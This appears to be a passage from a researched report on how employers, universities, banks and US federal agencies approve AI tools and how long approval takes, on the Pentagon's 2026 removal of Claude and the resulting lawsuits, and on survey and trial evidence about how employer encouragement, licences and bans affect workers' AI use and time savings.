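The insurer's staff still had AI during that time, because Copilot offered other models inside the boundary. They lost whatever advantage Claude had over the best of those models on their own tasks, which nobody appears to have measured. The loss could be close to zero for summaries of routine letters and much larger for long jobs that an agent does alone.

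Some AI tools arrive late in Europe for reasons other than data location rules. Google opened its Bard chatbot to users in the US and UK in March 2023 but in the EU only in July, after the Irish data protection regulator raised privacy questions that using a European data centre would not have resolved.

### Do location rules make data safer?

Storing data in Europe with a US provider only partly protects it from foreign governments, which is the usual argument for keeping it there. Under the CLOUD Act, US authorities can order the provider to hand over data held in Dublin as well as in Virginia, and staff abroad may have access to it. A European provider without US operations would offer better protection against American orders, though European authorities can also issue orders.

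Regional processing also reduces the number of countries whose authorities might claim power over the data. This is a fair reason to object to sending a letter to Australia for processing when European servers are busy. Regional processing also makes the insurer less dependent on the EU–US framework. If the Court of Justice annulled the framework, an insurer that ran everything in Europe would only have to sort out remote access and a few other exceptions, while one that used a US service might have to stop using that service.

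Critics reply that location rules add cost without adding security. The direct cost can be small. If a provider charged 10% more for European processing, the insurer's $720 monthly token bill from the earlier example would rise by $72. Scarce capacity and a narrower choice of models probably cost more, but are harder to quantify.

The security argument also has some merit. Microsoft defends remote access by saying that expert teams run and secure its services, and a strict ban on access from abroad might block an engineer who could stop an overnight attack. Storing data in Europe also doesn't protect against a weak password or a folder that the whole company can open, and both seem more likely than a US warrant to expose an injury claim.

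How much protection is worthwhile depends on the data. A defence ministry has good reason to worry about foreign orders, but an insurer handling letters about burst pipes has less. The insurer might sensibly allow those letters to be processed in the US and keep medical reports in Europe. But Copilot's Claude setting applies to users and groups, not to individual documents, so an analyst who handles both would have to follow the stricter rule for both.

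## How do organisations approve an AI tool, and why does it take time?

An employer checks more than the location of data before it lets staff use an AI tool. The University of Auckland tells staff on its *Generative AI tools* page to allow three to five weeks for the whole process. Approval can take much longer if requests queue up, reviewers work one after another, or every new version needs its own review.

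### From request to release

An employee usually starts by filling in a form. Georgia Tech's draft *AI Tool Approval Standard* (2026) requires staff at the public university in Atlanta to state the tool's exact edition, how they will access it, where it runs, what data they will put in and how a person will check the results. Auckland asks why the tools it has already approved won't do, which could end the claims analyst's request at once. If the hypothetical insurer already has Copilot, the analyst needs a reason for wanting Claude to summarise the same letters.

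Staff normally have to do without an AI tool until it is approved. SUNY Plattsburgh's *Requesting Review of an AI Tool or AI Use Case* tells staff not to buy the tool, accept the vendor's terms or connect it to university systems while a review is pending.

A risk rating then determines how thorough the review will be. The University of Oulu in Finland classifies a tool by what it is for, where it runs and how sensitive the data is. The University of Maryland, Baltimore, in *Ensuring Safe and Responsible Use of AI on Campus*, uses Microsoft's risk scores for cloud software and looks more closely at anything that scores below 7 out of 10. At this stage, Georgia Tech automatically rejects products from vendors that its state has banned, such as DeepSeek, even if staff would run the model on the university's own computers and send no data abroad.

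Security staff ask the provider for evidence that it protects its systems. Most large providers can supply some or all of these documents:

| Document | Who issues it | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 report | An independent accounting firm | The provider's security controls and, if it chooses, others such as confidentiality and privacy |
| ISO 27001 certificate | A certification body | How the provider manages information security risks |
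| ISO 42001 certificate | A certification body | How the provider manages the risks and effects of its AI systems |

A Type 1 SOC 2 report describes a provider's controls on a single date, while a Type 2 report tests whether they worked over a period, usually three to twelve months. A start-up that launched its product in September can't have a six-month Type 2 report before March, however good its security is. The reviewer also has to check that the report covers the product in question, since it may cover the provider's main service but not its newest one. Neither type of report tests the accuracy of the model's output, such as whether it summarises a letter correctly.

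Approval at Purdue University in Indiana is commonly delayed because vendors don't provide enough evidence. The university's review committee has found that most vendors make many claims without supporting them, for example that they follow a US government framework for managing AI risks. The committee then has to ask for documents.

Privacy staff consider how the tool could affect the people whose data it processes. The GDPR requires a data protection impact assessment when a use of personal data is likely to create a high risk for those people, and gives large-scale use of health data as an example. The insurer would therefore need an assessment before its analysts entered medical reports. It would have to describe the processing, explain why it is necessary and proportionate, assess the risks to customers and set out how it will reduce them. If the risk would remain high despite these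 measures, the insurer must consult the data protection regulator, which has eight weeks to respond and can take six more.

Combining harmless data can also create a risk. Georgia Tech gives the example of anonymised donor lists and public tax records, which together might reveal who the donors are. It sends requests to combine such data to its privacy staff, even if each dataset would pass by itself.

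Lawyers and purchasing staff check the contract's terms on training, confidentiality and liability. They can ask the provider to change a clause, but a small customer may have to accept the standard terms or go without the tool. Georgia Tech forbids staff to click "accept" on a tool's public terms, partly because it believes doing so weakens its position when it later negotiates for everyone.

Next, IT staff connect the tool to the company's sign-on system and decide which groups can use it, which connectors are turned on and how long it keeps chats. If an assistant searches shared files, IT staff should first restrict access to folders that too many people can open. Georgia Tech warns that personal accounts registered with work email addresses can cause conflicts when the university later claims its web domain to hand out licences.

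A pilot can test whether the tool does the job, which the security documents do not show. Suppose the insurer has 20 analysts compare summaries with the original letters. If they find no serious errors in *n* letters, the true rate of serious errors is probably below 3/*n*, at the usual 95% level of confidence. They would need about 300 letters without a serious error to conclude that the rate is below 1%. With only 30, they could conclude only that it is below 10%.

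If the tool passes, the employer usually approves only one edition of it, for certain data and uses. At Georgia Tech, a tool approved for a researcher's experiment needs another assessment before the personnel office can use it. Staff can challenge a refusal by sending new information, then by appealing to a committee and finally to the university's executives.

### How long do the reviews take?

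Most of the available figures for approval times are what universities tell their staff to expect. James Madison University in Virginia, for instance, asks departments to allow at least four weeks (*Technology Review process reminder*, 2023).

| University and type of review | Time to allow | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Purdue, low risk | 5 business days | The requester completes a checklist |
| Purdue, expedited | 2 weeks | Leaders need it urgently, or Purdue has approved something very similar |
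| Purdue, medium or high risk | Until the next monthly committee meeting | Answers are due a week before |
| Auckland | 3–5 weeks | The requester helps to compile privacy and security information |
| James Madison | At least 4 weeks | The count starts when IT has the information it needs |

The reported approval time depends on when counting starts. If a vendor takes three weeks to send its security report to James Madison University, the department waits at least seven weeks, though the university can accurately report a four-week review.

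The wait also depends on when a request arrives. Purdue's committee meets on the first Tuesday of each month, and the deadline for requests is a week before. A request that arrives on the deadline waits one week, but one that arrives a day later may wait nearly six.

There seem to be no published measurements of how long companies take to approve an AI tool. However, a few days of work could become a delay of many months if requests wait in queues, reviews happen one after another, and some reviews are repeated.

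**Queues.** If reviewers take requests in order, the wait for a new one is

*wait = requests already in the queue ÷ requests cleared per month*

With 60 requests waiting and 10 cleared each month, the analyst waits six months, even if the request takes only an afternoon to review. If 12 new requests arrive each month, the queue grows to 84 after a year, and the wait rises to more than eight months.

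FedRAMP, the US programme that authorises cloud services for federal agencies, has published enough figures to test this formula. In July 2025, it reported more than 100 authorisations in six months, or about 17 a month, and a queue of fewer than 15 (FedRAMP, 2025). The formula gives a wait of just under four weeks, which is close to the typical review time of under five weeks that FedRAMP reported.

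**Sequences.** When each reviewer waits for the one before, their times add up. The insurer's reviews might look like this:

| Step | Weeks |
|---|---|
| Request and risk rating | 1 |
| Security evidence | 4 |
| Data protection impact assessment | 3 |
| Legal and purchasing checks | 4 |
| Identity and access settings | 1 |
| Pilot | 4 |
| **Total** | **17** |

No step takes longer than a month, but the analyst waits about four months in total. Late changes can lengthen the wait. If the lawyers agree to a different processing region in week 12, the privacy staff may have to redo their three-week assessment, which would bring the total to 20 weeks. With a six-month queue before the first step, the total would be more than ten months.

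**Repetition.** Suppose a review takes *L* months, and the employer reviews a new version every *R* months, starting on the day the version comes out. Each version is *L* months old when staff get it. They keep it until the next approval, *R* months later, when it is *L* + *R* months old. The average age of the version in use is therefore halfway between the two:

*average age = L + R/2*

If a review takes four months and the employer reviews a new version every six months, staff use a version that is on average seven months old. Cutting the review to two months would lower the average to five months. Reviewing a new version every three months would lower it to five and a half, but would double the number of reviews.

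Repeat reviews can lengthen the queue for new tools. An employer that reviews each of its 30 approved tools every six months has 60 repeat reviews a year, or five a month. If its reviewers can handle ten reviews a month, repeat reviews take up half their time.

Providers can release models much faster than this. Google DeepMind released Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November 2026, its fourth model in seven weeks, according to the testing firm Artificial Analysis (*Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*, 2026). If that pace continued, nearly ten more models would come out during the insurer's 17-week review. It may well not continue, and the insurer would be unlikely to want every model, since they differ in price and purpose. But by the end of even a five-week review, Google could have released two or three models newer than the one reviewed.

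An employer that stays on an older version misses the newer models' improvements and may also pay more than it needs to, because model costs fall quickly.

### When can a provider change the model without a new review?

The repetition formula applies only if the employer reviews each version. Often an employer approves a product, and the provider later changes the model inside it. Georgia Tech's approvals specify an edition, the data and the use, so a newer model in the same edition does not seem to need a new request. If a vendor adds an AI feature to software that the university already uses, staff review the feature without reviewing the whole vendor again.

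When Microsoft turned on Claude in Copilot by default for most customers outside Europe, those customers' staff gained access to another company's models under a licence their employers had already approved. Administrators could turn Claude off, but only if they knew about the change.

An employer that builds its own tool has more control, because it can usually ask the provider for a dated version of a model and test the next one before switching. But providers eventually retire old versions, so it can't put off the switch indefinitely.

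*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, describes how the Pentagon tested Claude. Each time Anthropic supplied a new model, the Pentagon and the cloud companies that hosted it ran security tests before approving it for operations. They also gave the model prompts that resembled real work and compared its answers with those of people and earlier models. Anthropic responded to feedback but did not run or supervise the evaluation.

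For ordinary office work, reviewing every model seems excessive. A sensible compromise is to reopen the review when a change affects the reasons for the original approval. Such changes would include a new subprocessor, a new processing location, a longer retention period or a connector that lets a chatbot change records. If only the model changes, the insurer could rerun its pilot letters in a day or two. This would catch a model that had become worse at summarising injuries, which a contract review would miss.

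### German works councils

In Germany, some employers need approval from a works council elected by their employees as well as from their own reviewers. Section 87 of the Works Constitution Act gives the council a say over technology designed to monitor employees' behaviour or performance. The Federal Labour Court has long applied this to any system capable of such monitoring, whatever the employer intends. The rule will generally cover business AI accounts, because they usually record who used them and when, and often what they typed.

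The council will want to know who can read these records and whether managers may use them to judge staff. Since 2021 the law has entitled it to an outside expert, paid for by the employer, when it has to assess AI. If the two sides can't agree, a conciliation board with a neutral chair decides. If the insurer were German and began these talks only after its pilot, a two-month negotiation would extend the process from 17 weeks to about 26.

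In January 2024, the Hamburg Labour Court refused to stop an employer from letting staff use ChatGPT through private accounts, because the employer could not see the records in those accounts and so could not use them for monitoring. By this reasoning, the rule may require a German insurer to get the council's agreement for a business account that protects customers' data, but not for personal accounts that protect it less. However, this was a lower court's decision, and other judges may disagree.

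### Banks' rules on models

US banks have long had to check the models they use, for example to decide who gets a loan. From 2011 they followed guidance known as SR 11-7. Banks were to keep a list of their models. People who had not built a model were to test its assumptions and results, and the bank was to keep monitoring it after release. The guidance also covered models from outside vendors.

On 17 April 2026, the three federal banking agencies replaced this guidance with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), also known as SR 26-2. The Federal Reserve expects it to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. In *Model Risk Management* (2026), the OCC, which supervises national banks, describes the new approach as based on risk, so a bank can spend more effort on the models that could do the most damage.

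The new guidance leaves out generative AI and agents. According to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell, banks still have to manage these tools under general expectations for risk and governance. The agencies plan to ask for information on how banks use them, which may lead to more specific rules.

SR 11-7 defined a model as a method that produces quantitative estimates, which fits a credit score much better than a summary of a letter. Banks that applied it to chatbots had to validate systems whose training data and inner workings they could not inspect. Federal guidance no longer requires this, but banks also have no specific standard to meet. A cautious bank may keep its old procedure until it knows what the agencies want. An international bank must also consider other countries' rules, and Charles River Associates finds in *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) that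 countries' approaches increasingly differ.

### Federal authorisation in the United States

A US federal agency generally needs FedRAMP authorisation for a cloud service, including a cloud-based AI tool, before it puts government data in it. Under the standard process, called Rev5, the provider documents its security controls and an independent assessor tests them. A federal agency then reviews the results and, if it accepts the risk, issues an authority to operate. FedRAMP staff do the final review. After that, the provider has to keep reporting on its security, and other agencies can reuse the evidence instead of starting again.

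FedRAMP says the biggest single challenge over many years has been getting an agency to sponsor the service. Sponsorship takes work from an agency's security staff, and a provider without a government customer may struggle to find a sponsor. In the meantime, employees at other agencies can't use the service, however secure it is.

The General Services Administration, which runs FedRAMP, announced in August 2025 that it had cut authorisation from an average of more than a year to about five weeks (GSA, 2025). However, FedRAMP's own figure of under five weeks covers only the final review. It excludes the time a provider spends preparing, finding a sponsoring agency and going through that agency's review. FedRAMP cleared its backlog, and later in 2025 it reported final reviews of under 30 days (FedRAMP, 2025).

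FedRAMP is replacing Rev5 with a faster route called 20x. FedRAMP will not accept Rev5 submissions after 11 June 2027, according to its *What milestone must be reached by June 2027*. Most providers need an authority to operate from a sponsoring agency before they can submit, so a provider only now looking for a sponsor has about six months to find one and complete the agency's review.

Approval to work with classified information takes even longer. Anthropic's vetting for a Top Secret facility clearance took 18 months, according to Lin. Anthropic also obtained FedRAMP authorisation at the highest level in June 2025, but the government withdrew its approval in an afternoon eight months later.

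### How the Pentagon withdrew its approval of Claude

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024 under terms that prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to add an "any lawful use" clause to its AI contracts. Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions, but on 26 February it refused to drop these two.

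The next day, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, and that no military contractor could do business with it. The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude immediately, and the Treasury removed it within a week. On 28 February, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission turned down a pending request to authorise a Claude model.

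The Pentagon itself could not move that fast, and in early March its chief information officer gave its units 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. Most employers would face the same problem on a smaller scale. If the insurer lost its only AI tool and needed 17 weeks to approve another, its analysts would have none during that time.

The order to remove Claude also covered defence contractors. Many began looking for ways to stop relying on it, and trade associations told the court that their members had no clear guidance on products already built with Claude's help. Outside defence, one of Anthropic's partners switched to a competitor's model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration, and more than 100 business customers asked Anthropic what the designation meant for them. This evidence comes from Anthropic and from industry groups that wanted the designation overturned, but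 Lin found that the government had not disputed it.

The Pentagon had used two laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts, with opposite results.

| | Section 3252 of the defence procurement code | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
| Early ruling | Suspended the designation on 26 March | Refused to suspend it on 8 April |
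| Main ruling | Unlawful, 27 August | Lawful, by 2 votes to 1, 25 September |
| What followed | The government planned to appeal | Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case on 13 October |

Lin ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. She also found that Hegseth had no authority to stop contractors from dealing with Anthropic on unrelated business. Stanciuc (2026), in *US judge strikes down Pentagon blacklist of Anthropic as illegal retaliation*, reported that the government planned to appeal.

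The Washington judges applied a broader definition of supply-chain risk. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority held that a supplier's motives don't matter if it could change a product so that it stops working for the military. They found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought the law was aimed at sabotage and deception and did not cover a contractor that openly enforces its own restrictions.

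The courts also drew different conclusions from the way Anthropic updates Claude. Anthropic can't alter or switch off a model once the Pentagon has installed it. Lin noted that the Pentagon could test each new model before using it, and that the government had not explained why such tests would miss a hidden problem. The Washington majority replied that the Pentagon can't stay on old models forever, and that Anthropic shapes each new one through training. Both points are fair, since testing can reveal unwanted behaviour in a new version but can't oblige the provider to supply one without it.

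The designation under the 2018 law remains in force. It lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude and bar it from Defense Department work, according to *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026). Because of Lin's ruling, contractors appear free to use Claude for their other customers. The request for a rehearing was still pending on 20 November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thought the full court would probably grant it.

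If Anthropic wins its case, the Pentagon still might not return to Claude, because even Lin's ruling leaves it free to choose its suppliers. By September, the Pentagon had already moved about 90% of its classified AI work to other systems, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*.

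## Does providing or restricting tools change how many people use them?

Employees are far more likely to use AI when their employer encourages it, and somewhat more likely when the employer supplies a tool. Few employers ban AI outright, but bans appear to cut use by about two-thirds. Most of this evidence comes from comparing employers that chose different policies, so it can't establish that the policies caused the differences in use. In an experiment that assigned licences at random at 66 companies, nine in ten workers tried the tool, but fewer than half used it in a typical week.

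### Encouragement, tools and training

For *Mind the Gap* (2026), Bick, Blandin and colleagues surveyed workers in the US, Germany, the UK, France, Italy, Sweden and the Netherlands. They collected about 5,000 responses per country in May and June 2025 and about 3,000 in January and February 2026. In the second round, 43% of US workers used generative AI for their jobs, compared with 32% of workers in the six European countries. The European rates ranged from 26% in Italy to 36% in the UK.

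The gap in time spent using AI is wider. US workers spent 5.2% of their working hours using AI, roughly double the share in the UK, Sweden and the Netherlands and more than triple the share in Germany, France and Italy.

Prices for individuals don't explain these gaps. ChatGPT Plus costs $20 a month in the US and about €20 plus tax in Europe, and anyone in the seven countries can use the basic versions of ChatGPT and Gemini for free.

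In 2026 the researchers also asked employees whether their employer encouraged them to use AI, provided at least one AI tool, or offered training. The answers predicted use very well:

| What the employer does | Share of workers who use AI |
|---|---|
| None of the three | 10% |
| Provides a tool, but no encouragement or training | 21% |
| Encourages AI, but provides no tool or training | 47% |

Training did not predict higher use once the researchers accounted for encouragement and tools. The overall pattern held when they controlled for country, age, education, gender, industry, occupation and firm size.

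Encouraging staff to use AI doesn't count as providing it. If the hypothetical insurer's chief executive urged all staff to experiment with AI but bought no licences, the claims analyst would belong in the table's last row. Nearly half of the workers in that row use AI anyway, with tools their employer doesn't supply. As *From Exposure to Adoption* (2026) points out, generative AI is cheap and easy enough that workers can get it without their employer, so provision might matter less than it did for earlier office technology.

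Encouragement may still matter partly because it implies that workers are allowed to use AI, at least for some tasks. The 10% group probably includes people whose employers forbid AI, people whose employers have never mentioned it and people whose jobs offer little use for it. The three questions can't separate these groups, so approval could explain some of the 37-point difference between encouraged and unencouraged workers.

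Causation could also run the other way. Firms may encourage AI where it is already useful. Controlling for occupation and industry removes only the broad differences between jobs, not the difference between an analyst who handles long letters and one who mostly answers the phone. People who use AI may also be more likely to notice and remember that their employer recommended it.

Bick and colleagues say that their evidence is correlational. In each country, worker and firm characteristics explained 16% to 19% of the variation in who uses AI, and adding encouragement raised this to between 42% and 47%. Because the answer to one question explains so much of the variation, it may also reflect other factors, such as how useful AI is in the job.

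### Does encouragement explain the gap between the US and Europe?

Bick and colleagues used a standard method, the Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition, to divide the gap between the US and each European country into a part that measured characteristics account for and a remainder. For each characteristic, the explained part is

*explained part = (US share − European share of workers with the characteristic) × difference the characteristic makes to use in the US*

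Suppose that half of US workers are graduates, and that 60% of graduates and 30% of other workers use AI, so overall use is 45%. In a European country where only a third of workers are graduates, overall use would be 40% if both groups used AI at the US rates. If actual use there is 35%, education explains 5 points of the 10-point gap with the US and leaves the other 5 unexplained.

The actual gap averaged 10.9 points across both survey rounds, excluding the self-employed. Differences in age, education, sex, occupation, industry and firm size accounted for 6.1 points, or 55%. Most of that came from the kinds of jobs and firms in each country, and about a third from demographics.

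When the researchers added encouragement to the calculation, they could account for more than 95% of the gap in five of the six countries and 67% in the UK. Encouragement alone accounted for 80% of the average gap. This 80% and the earlier 55% add up to more than 100% because they come from separate calculations and overlap. The overlap presumably arises because the jobs and firms that use AI most also encourage it most.

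This result is not direct evidence about licences, because the researchers hadn't asked about tool provision in 2025 and so left it out of the decomposition. Tools and encouragement often come together, so some of what was attributed to encouragement may be due to tools. In the US, 42% of employees reported having both, compared with 17% in France and 16% in Italy. Another 44% of US employees reported no encouragement, tools or training, compared with about 70% in France and Italy.

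Encouragement can account for the gap in this calculation without causing it. The calculation shows that use in Europe would be close to the US level if European workers reported encouragement as often as US workers do, and if it made as much difference to them as it appears to make in the US. If US firms encourage AI more because they have found more uses for it, emailing Italian workers to encourage them would raise use by much less.

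### What do the Danish surveys add?

The best evidence on restrictions comes from Denmark, though it dates from 2023 and 2024. For *The unequal adoption of ChatGPT exacerbates existing inequalities among workers* (2025), the economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed 18,000 workers in 11 occupations that AI could strongly affect, including accountants, office clerks, lawyers and teachers. According to Chicago Booth's *Which Workers Are Embracing AI?*, about 40% said they needed more training, 35% said their employer restricted use, and only 10% cited a fear that AI would replace them.

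The barriers people named may not be the ones that stopped them. An employee with little interest in ChatGPT might find it easier to mention a company rule than to say so. In an experiment within the survey, the researchers told a randomly chosen group of workers how much time experts thought ChatGPT could save them. These workers raised their own estimates, but a follow-up survey found that they were no more likely to start using it. This suggests that not knowing about the benefits wasn't the main obstacle, but the experiment can't show whether the obstacle was a rule, a lack of skill or habit.

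A year later the same researchers surveyed about 25,000 workers in these occupations for *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025). Employers explicitly encouraged 43% of these workers to use AI chatbots, allowed another 21% to use them, and explicitly prohibited about 6% from doing so. The remaining 30% presumably had no clear policy or didn't know of one. There seems to be no newer figure on bans from a survey of this size.

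Encouragement again made a large difference. Among comparable Danish workers in the same occupation, 47% of those not encouraged to use chatbots had used one for work, compared with 83% of those who were encouraged. Daily use was 8% without encouragement and 21% with it. The 47% is much higher than the 10% in the seven-country survey, but the two groups differ. The Danish survey covered only occupations well suited to AI, asked whether people had ever used it for work, and counted workers as unencouraged if their employer merely allowed AI or supplied a tool.

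The Danish data give some reason to doubt that firms simply encourage AI where it is most useful. Firm characteristics such as age, size and productivity explained only 1.3% of the variation in encouragement within an occupation, so similar firms often had different policies for similar workers. The results also held when Humlum and Vestergaard controlled for the tasks each worker performed, and when they used coworkers' reports of the employer's policy. But the results could still reflect managers who are keen on AI and both encourage it and hire people who like it.

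Users whose employers encouraged AI also reported 10% to 40% greater benefits than other users. If encouragement only drew in reluctant people with less to gain, the average benefit per user should have fallen. Humlum and Vestergaard conclude that employers who encourage AI mainly make it more useful, for instance by adapting it to the work. This is plausible, but the same pattern would appear if the firms that encouraged AI had better uses for it that the survey didn't capture.

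In Denmark, employer training was associated with much higher use, while Bick and colleagues found no such association once they had accounted for encouragement and the provision of tools. The two findings may be compatible, because the Danish researchers looked at each policy separately, and a firm that runs a course usually also wants its staff to use the tool.

Humlum and Vestergaard also found that where employers banned chatbots, use was about a third of the usual rate. Bans don't stop everyone, but they seem to stop most people. Bans remained in some occupations that handle sensitive data, such as financial advice, or need high accuracy, such as law.

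A rough calculation suggests that lifting bans would raise overall AI use much less than encouraging more workers to use it. If the usual rate is 47%, a ban lowers it to about 16%. Lifting every ban would raise use by 31 points among the 6% of workers under one, or about 2 points overall. If employers instead encouraged the 57% of workers they don't yet encourage, and use among them rose from 47% to 83%, the overall rate would rise by about 20 points. Both estimates assume that the policies caused the whole difference in use, so they are probably too high.

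The 6% covers only explicit bans on chatbots, not narrower rules such as one against entering customers' data. Not providing AI tools is also more common than banning them. In *Use of Gen AI in the Workplace*, Hashim, Kosar and van der Klaauw (2026) concluded from a November 2025 US survey that a significant share of employers were not yet providing AI tools or training.

### Licences assigned at random

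Assigning licences at random removes the main weakness of these surveys, because keen workers are no more likely than others to get one. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) used this method to study 7,137 workers at 66 large firms between September 2023 and October 2024. Half received Microsoft 365 Copilot and the other half did not. Three of the four researchers worked for Microsoft, which also supplied the data on how people used its software.

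More than 90% of the workers with a licence used Copilot at least once in six months. But they used it in 41% of weeks on average, and only 1.6% used it every week. Weekly use peaked at 55% when people first got access and settled at around 37% in the last two months.

Licence holders' use of Copilot ranged from 6.3% of weeks at the firm with the lowest rate to 75% at the firm with the highest. A worker's firm explained 25.6% of the differences in use, more than twice as much as the worker's earlier habits with email, meetings and documents, and more than five times as much as industry. All of these firms had bought the same product and wanted to try it early, so something other than the licence must account for the range. Dillon and colleagues suggest training or management, but they couldn't measure either.

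The trial measured use of Copilot, not of AI tools in general. Workers without a licence could still use ChatGPT, and some workers with a licence may have switched to Copilot from another tool. The licences therefore probably had a smaller effect on total AI use than the Copilot figures suggest.

Other features of the trial may have kept use low. *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025), a companion report, explains that most firms kept their highest-priority workers out of the trial because each participant had only a 50% chance of getting a licence. The typical participant had just one close colleague with Copilot, so teams had little reason to change how they worked together. The trial also relied on models from 2023 and 2024, which were much weaker than today's.

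In a more recent experiment at Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce company, customer service agents with access to an AI assistant also used it only part of the time, in 21.5% of their chats, according to *Generative AI in Action* (2026). Use grew during the experiment as agents became more familiar with the tool.

The UK government has published three evaluations of Copilot. The Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025) covers 12 organisations. Two of them also published their own studies, the Department for Work and Pensions in *An Evaluation of DWP’s Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026) and the Department for Business and Trade in *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025).

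| Trial | Licences | Who got them | Share of licence holders using Copilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dillon and colleagues | About half of 7,137 workers | Workers drawn at random | About 37% each week by the end |
| Government Digital Service | 20,000 | A spread of staff across departments | About 80% at least once in 30 days |
| Department for Work and Pensions | 3,549 | Volunteers and people nominated by colleagues | Most survey respondents daily or weekly |
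| Department for Business and Trade | 1,000 | About 70% volunteers, 30% drawn at random | 64% each week, 30% on a working day |

Usage rates depend heavily on the period measured. At the Department for Business and Trade, the same group had a rate of 64% measured weekly and 30% measured by working day, and its monthly rate would have been higher still. An employer that reports 80% adoption after a trial may therefore have many staff who use the tool only occasionally. Licence holders at the department took an average of 72 actions with Copilot over 63 working days, or slightly more than one a day.

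Weekly use was much higher there than in the trial by Dillon and colleagues, probably partly because most of the civil servants had volunteered. If the insurer let its 200 keenest staff try Copilot and 64% used it each week, it shouldn't expect the same rate from the other 800.

None of these trials tested encouragement separately from access. *Moving Laggards* (Alfaro et al., 2026), an experiment registered in May, should come closer. The plan was to randomly assign about 10,000 employees to four groups: emails with incentives and examples of use, training, both, or neither. One aim is to learn what changes the behaviour of people who have access to AI but don't use it. If the emails raise use and the training doesn't, that would support the survey findings of Bick and colleagues.

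### How much time does access save?

Estimates of the time AI saves are fairly consistent, given how differently researchers obtained them. The table converts the British figures using a 7.5-hour day and Dillon and colleagues' figures using a 40-hour week.

| Source | Group | Time saved, as a share of working hours | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bick and colleagues | AI users in seven countries | 5.8% | Users' estimates |
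| Humlum and Vestergaard | AI users in 11 Danish occupations | 2.8% | Users' estimates |
| Government Digital Service | Copilot users | About 6% (26 minutes a day) | Users' estimates |
| Department for Work and Pensions | Copilot users | About 4% (19 minutes a day) | Staff estimates, compared with non-users |
| Dillon and colleagues | Everyone with a licence | About 3% (1.3 hours a week), email only | Software records |

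Bick and colleagues estimate that AI saves 2.3% of all working hours in the US and 1.4% in the European countries, including the hours of workers who don't use it.

The British figure of 26 minutes saved a day is probably too high for a typical licence holder. At the Department for Business and Trade's rate of 1.14 actions a day, each action would have to save about 23 minutes. Respondents to the cross-government survey seem to have been heavier users, since 39% reported using Copilot several times a day. The survey also had no comparison group. The Department for Work and Pensions compared users with non-users and got a lower figure, but it also relied on self-reports, and its users had volunteered or been chosen by colleagues.

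Dillon and colleagues have the strongest evidence, because they combined a random draw with records of what people did. Workers had spent 11.7 hours a week on email before the trial, and those who received a licence cut this by 1.3 hours on average. The average includes people who ignored Copilot. To estimate the effect on regular users, who used it in at least half of the weeks, the researchers in effect calculated

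*saving per regular user = average saving ÷ increase in the share of regular users*

The estimated saving was 3.6 hours a week, or 31% of email time. Dividing 1.3 by 3.6 shows that the licences turned about 36% of workers into regular Copilot users. The calculation attributes the whole saving to these workers, so 3.6 hours is too high if occasional users also saved time.

The average saving of 1.3 hours a week is more than five hours a month, enough to cover a $30 seat even if only a fifth of the saved time became useful work. But the workers answered about as many emails as before, spent no less time in meetings and completed no more documents. Dillon and colleagues think people changed what they could change alone, while shortening meetings or dividing work differently would have required their coworkers to change too.

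Other studies have also found little evidence of extra output. The Department for Business and Trade found no evidence that the time savings had improved productivity, and some tasks, such as scheduling, took longer with Copilot. *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026), a survey of workers, found almost no correlation (0.008) between time saved on a task and the change in that task's output. But workers may be using the saved time to do more of other work. In Denmark, 80% of users who saved time spent it on other tasks, and fewer than 10% took more breaks or leisure. For example, a claims analyst who finishes letters sooner might help with the phones, which increases the total work done but not the number of letters.

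Humlum and Vestergaard linked their surveys to Danish payroll records up to June 2024 and found no effect on earnings or recorded hours. They could rule out an average effect larger than 1%.

These savings are also much smaller than those in experiments on single tasks. Bick and colleagues list eight such studies, whose productivity gains range from 5% to 96% and average 31%. Researchers tend to pick tasks that suit AI and ask people to concentrate on them, while the typical Danish user used a chatbot only every third or fourth day.

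### What happens when people lose access?

*Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (2026) describes a diary study in which knowledge workers went without language models for four days and noticed gaps in how they worked. Taking the tools away like this can show what people rely on, but it doesn't measure how much less they get done.

On 1 April 2023, Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns. The service returned in late April after OpenAI responded to them. In *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024) compared more than 36,000 GitHub users in Italy, Austria, France and Spain over the four working days before the ban and the four after it began. GitHub is a website where programmers store and share code.

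Without ChatGPT, experienced Italian programmers produced about as much as before, apart from a small drop in routine work such as fixing bugs. Less experienced programmers did slightly better, and were about 10% more likely to record any output in the first two working days. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that beginners had been losing time to mistakes in ChatGPT's code that they couldn't easily spot.

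*Beyond Code* (2025), another study of software development during the ban, found instead that productivity in Italy fell by 8.7% in the first week. The two studies may have compared different kinds of programmers or measured output differently, and both results cover only the first days after the ban. ChatGPT also writes much better code now than it did in early 2023, so a beginner would be less likely to benefit from losing it today.

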